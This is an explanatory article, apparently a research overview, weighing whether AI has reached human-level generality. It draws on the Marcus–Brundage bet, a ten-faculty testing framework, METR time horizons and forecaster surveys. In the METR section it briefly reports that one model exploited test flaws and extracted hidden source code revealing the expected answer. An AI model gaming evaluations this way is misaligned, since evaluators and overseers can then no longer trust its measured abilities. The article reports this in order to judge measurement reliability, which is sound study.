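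Very few well-educated adults could write the screenplay, so that criticism of it is fair. But Marcus and Brundage made their bet at the end of 2024, so Marcus didn't choose the tasks to exclude Astra. On the day of Astra's release, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had completed any of them. Three days later he thought Astra might complete one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

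*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains why both charges are so easy to make. If AGI means matching people on a set of tasks, whoever makes the claim can choose the set and widen or narrow it after seeing the results. One safeguard is to name the tasks and the pass mark in advance, which Marcus and Brundage did but Brockman and Huang didn't.

### Predictions on which the two sides differ

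Some of the disagreement is only about what the words mean. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they were general even though they did many things badly. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, also bases his case on generality. Either of them could accept every failure Marcus describes and still say AGI is here. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's reply to the Nature article, argues that the question is flawed because human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

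Other parts of the dispute are about what machines can do. Chen and colleagues don't list forecasts, so most of the middle column below is inferred from their position. The last row is Brockman's own prediction.

| Question | If human-level generality has arrived | If Marcus and his co-authors are right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do scores fall when a familiar task changes slightly? | About as much as people's | Much more | Mixed: Opus 5 did badly on an unusual game, but Astra did very well on secret ones |
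| Can models do open-ended work that is hard to mark automatically? | Usually, at the level of a competent person | Often not | The best model passed on 41.3% of freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best system 13 months earlier |
| Do models recognise when the evidence is too thin to judge? | About as well as people | No, they answer confidently anyway | The study of news ratings favours the critics, but dates from 2025 |
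| How many of the ten tasks in the bet can AI do? | Most of those that ordinary people can do | Few | One or two, by Marcus's estimate |
| Will AI soon do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer? | Yes, by about 2028 | No, basic failures will persist | Not yet: Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench |

Since February, results on new games have given more support to Chen and colleagues. Results on freelance work are harder to interpret because the two sides would compare the machine with different people. The best model can do a wider range of these projects than any one person, though a team of specialists would do much better. But an adult who could do none of them could still start an office job and become noticeably more useful within a month, and critics say machines still lack this kind of competence.

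## What would count as progress, and what do forecasters expect?

The AGI Society notes that no test of general intelligence is generally accepted, so Brockman and Huang could announce AGI without having to pass an agreed test. Researchers have proposed many tests, some that would measure mental abilities one at a time and others that would check whether a machine can do a whole job.

### Ten abilities, one at a time

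In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, while the remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

| Faculty | Example of what it includes | Are good tests scarce? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Counting the objects in a scene | |
| Generation | Speaking a sentence with the right stress | |
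| Attention | Ignoring distractions for a long time | Yes |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching someone | Yes |
| Memory | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop | |
| Reasoning | Finding the likeliest explanation for some observations | |
| Metacognition | Judging how likely one's own answer is to be right | Yes |
| Executive functions | Holding back a habitual response | Yes |
| Problem solving | Working out how a falling object will move | |
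| Social cognition | Negotiating with someone who wants something else | Yes |

Testers would give the system several tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, so that a quirk in one doesn't skew the result. They should be private, so that the system can't have trained on the answers, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the scores. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers would work out what percentage of these people the system beats at each faculty. For example, a system that beats 700 of 1,000 people at memory is at the 70th percentile for memory. The system's profile consists of its percentiles for all ten faculties.

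Suppose one system is at the 60th percentile for all ten faculties, and another is at the 99th for eight but does worse than everybody in the sample at learning and metacognition. The uneven system has the higher average, 79 against 60, but many jobs need all ten faculties. It might write a superb grant application, fail to notice that it had the budget wrong, and repeat the mistake in the next application after someone corrected it. The even system would write a fairly ordinary application and then improve. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

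They count a score below the human median as a significant weakness. This standard is stricter than it looks, because few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3, roughly the usual figure for varied mental tests, only about 4 per cent of adults would be. A machine slightly below the median in one or two faculties could therefore be as versatile as most people. Coming last is more telling, because in a sample of 1,000, at most ten people can come last at something, one for each faculty. A machine that comes last at two therefore has a very unusual profile by human standards.

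Nobody can yet draw up a full profile, because half the faculties lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning, the faculty in which critics think machines are weakest. They added executive functions to the list when Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Nobody has shown that the ten scores would predict how well a system does a real job either, so the framework recommends also testing systems on real work.

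### Whole jobs

In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee with whatever it finds there. Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree.

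All three tests show whether a machine can combine its abilities, which passing separate tests of ten faculties wouldn't guarantee. They are less useful for finding out why a machine failed. A robot that fails to make coffee may have failed to see the kettle, dropped it or forgotten what it was doing. The employment test also has a loophole, since thousands of narrow machines could pass it together even if none were versatile.

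*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes something close to a small employment test. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead its capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. One research group's work is a narrow sample of jobs, but somebody needed these tasks done. The nearest evidence on the coffee test is Laurente-Ticong's report that the simulated humanoid put no laundry in the washing machine, whichever model controlled it.

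The AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with these proposals a week after the model's release. Its main independent evidence was Astra's result on the ARC-AGI-3 games. It listed only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. It added that no one had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

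The society also collected OpenAI's own scores for Astra. It got 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. It got 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model works by typing commands, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests office procedures. These percentages have no common human baseline, so they can't show whether Astra is stronger in mathematics than in office work, or how it compares with people in either field. Hardly any adult could solve a Tier 4 problem, so even 5 per cent on that test would be far above the human median.

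### Eight tasks out of ten

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage propose a test that falls between a list of abilities and a whole job. They say that ordinary adults can do four of its tasks, two need an expert, and four would challenge the most proficient people. The table is based on the assumption that they list the tasks in that order.

| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
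| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The best in the world | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

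A machine must do eight tasks to pass, and only six are below the top level, so it needs at least two of the feats in the last row. Converting proofs looks the easiest of those, since OpenAI says it used Astra to formalise its proposed Navier–Stokes proof. A machine that could do that and the six lower-level tasks would need one more, so the bet might depend on whether the judges consider some mathematical result “paradigm-shifting” and think that people contributed little to it.

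An ordinary adult would score about four, so failing the test doesn't show that a machine is less versatile than a person. Failing to follow a film, however, would suggest that it is.

The rules are more lenient about preparation. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task, using about $1 million of computing and about ten person-weeks of work. The rationale is that nobody writes a great screenplay without having seen a film. That is fair, but winning the bet this way would show that engineers can adapt a machine to many tasks at moderate cost, and would leave open whether the machine could adapt itself. The list also leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robot hardware.

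### How long a task a machine can finish

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures something simpler. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time that a human expert needs, not the time that the model takes. METR times professionals on most of its tasks, runs each model on each task six times, and fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

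chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the expert's time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizon estimates in METR's data file as of October 2026. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April had the longest, with a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50 per cent reliability and 3.1 hours at 80 per cent. Those two figures imply a b of about 0.8, from which the formula gives the horizon at any other reliability level.

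| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | About 3½ minutes |

The last two rows extend the curve beyond METR's published estimates. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But by this extrapolation, an employer who could tolerate only one failure in a hundred might have to keep this model to jobs of a few minutes, so the headline figure is a poor guide to reliability.

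*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Metavert, METR's later fit for the period since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about three years later.

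Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic because they are marked automatically, involve no other people, and rarely have a penalty for mistakes. Those are good reasons not to read 12 hours as a day and a half of somebody's job. But they don't explain away a 180-fold rise, because if the human times were three times too long, they would inflate the old models' results as well as the new ones'.

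The measurements have nevertheless become much less certain. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the plausible range for Mythos Preview's time horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert reports that Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts excluded, and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

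The time horizon has a more basic limit as a measure of breadth, because nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Even among METR's own tasks, the length of a task only roughly predicts whether a model can do it. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

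OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the same thing in real work. In October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure was 35 per cent. The kind of work made a bigger difference than its length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

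METR widened its tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include longer tasks and some that call for judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks concern research, so they widen the measure only a little, but the results suggest that a long time horizon in programming is a poor guide to how well a model does work that can't be scored automatically.

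### What to ask of a new result

The results supporting a claim of human-like versatility must all come from one system. For example, the Navier–Stokes proof from OpenAI's internal model can't be added to Astra's score on the ARC games. Burnell and colleagues want to test a model together with its tools, which makes sense because people use them together. But if engineers write new software for each test, their work accounts for some of the breadth.

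Outside testers should choose the tasks after the developer has stopped changing the system, and the tasks should be of a different kind from any announced beforehand. Otherwise a high score may reflect only good preparation, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

Researchers should report a system's score in its weakest area as well as its average, since one missing ability can spoil a job that needs ten. They should also report how many examples, attempts or corrections the system needed, because unfamiliar work rarely comes with thousands of examples. METR's time horizon doesn't measure this, because every attempt starts from scratch.

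A machine has to be reliable over time as well as on a single attempt. A person who does good work one day will usually still do good work three weeks later, after files have accumulated and the instructions have changed. A test that lasts an afternoon can't show whether a machine can do the same.

In this invented example, testers choose twenty office jobs, such as arranging a museum's loans and booking patients into a clinic. One system does each job for twenty working days, and so do forty adults who are new to the work.

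| | Typical newcomer | System |
|---|---|---|
| Software and weights | – | The same for all twenty jobs |
| Preparation for these jobs | None | None that an outside audit could find |
| Average result | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
| Worst result | Acceptable work at the clinic | Worse than all forty people at the clinic |
| Corrections per day, weeks 1 to 4 | 12, 8, 5, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Days without a serious mistake | 99% | 92% |

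The system passes on the first three rows. This result would be better evidence of versatility than another mathematical record, because nobody had prepared the system for any of the jobs and it beat most newcomers on average.

The system fails on the other three. At the clinic, perhaps, priorities changed by word of mouth and it never caught up. It also didn't learn. Over the four weeks it needed 100 corrections and the newcomer needed 140, so a manager looking only at the first month would prefer the system. If the newcomer stays at three a day, both will have needed 200 after eight weeks, and the newcomer will need less supervision from then on. The seemingly small difference in reliability also compounds over time. If mistakes are independent, the newcomer has an 82 per cent chance of getting through twenty days without a serious one (0.99 to the twentieth power), while the system has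 a 19 per cent chance.

An employer could sensibly use such a system for short assignments, but the trial would not support a claim that it matches people across office work. If a later version had the same average but needed one correction a day instead of five, one of the main objections to calling it versatile would no longer apply.

### What forecasters are predicting

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are answering different questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Forecasts of nearer events appear in Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences*, a post discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten, and *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting site Metaculus.

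| Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents do software tasks that take people 8 hours or more, at least half the time, by the end of March 2027 | 90% | Khoja |
| AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 | 25% | Astral Codex Ten |
| AI can do eight of the ten tasks in the bet by the end of 2027 | 17% | Metaculus, January 2025 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027, median 2047 | Survey of AI researchers, 2023 |
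| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2116 | Survey of AI researchers, 2023 |

According to METR's estimates, the 8-hour event had already happened by April 2026, since even the low end of the range for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours. The event concerned only software, so it did not settle any question about generality.

The forecasts on Metaculus depended heavily on the threshold. Forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed feats before 2030, but only a 17 per cent chance that Brundage would win his bet with Marcus, which required eight by the end of 2027. The first question's later deadline explains part of the difference. Brundage was much more confident than the forecasters. He risked $20,000 to Marcus's $2,000, which is a fair bet only for someone at least 91 per cent sure of winning. These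 forecasts predate the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to the current odds.

The occupation milestone in the 2023 survey is the most demanding event in the table, and no human comes close to meeting it. A machine that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still not meet it if good primary-school teachers remained better at their jobs. The researchers answered before the reasoning models and the big gains on the ARC games, so some may now give earlier dates.

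The survey also shows how much such dates depend on the wording of the question. The median dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation were 69 years apart, although both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Either many researchers think an occupation is much more than its tasks, or they hadn't thought the question through.

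METR's trend also shows how the predicted date depends on the definition. If we assume that time horizons keep doubling every 129 days, starting from Mythos Preview in April 2026, we can estimate when a model could do tasks that take an expert a working year of 2,000 hours.

| What the model must do | Date if the trend holds |
|---|---|
| Year-long software tasks, half the time | September 2028 |
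| The same, four times out of five | July 2029 |
| The same, in a field where horizons are a tenth as long | September 2030 |
| The same, in a field where they are a thousandth as long | Early 2033 |

This calculation extends the trend and is not a forecast. Naam argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. The trend could also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI, although human researchers still direct the work.

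In the table, requiring more reliability adds about ten months, and moving to a field where models are a thousand times further behind adds three and a half years. Neither change brings the projected date close to 2047, the earlier of the survey's two medians. Anyone who still accepts 2047 must therefore expect the trend to slow sharply, or think that some work depends on abilities that task length doesn't measure, such as manual skill or getting better at a job over several months.
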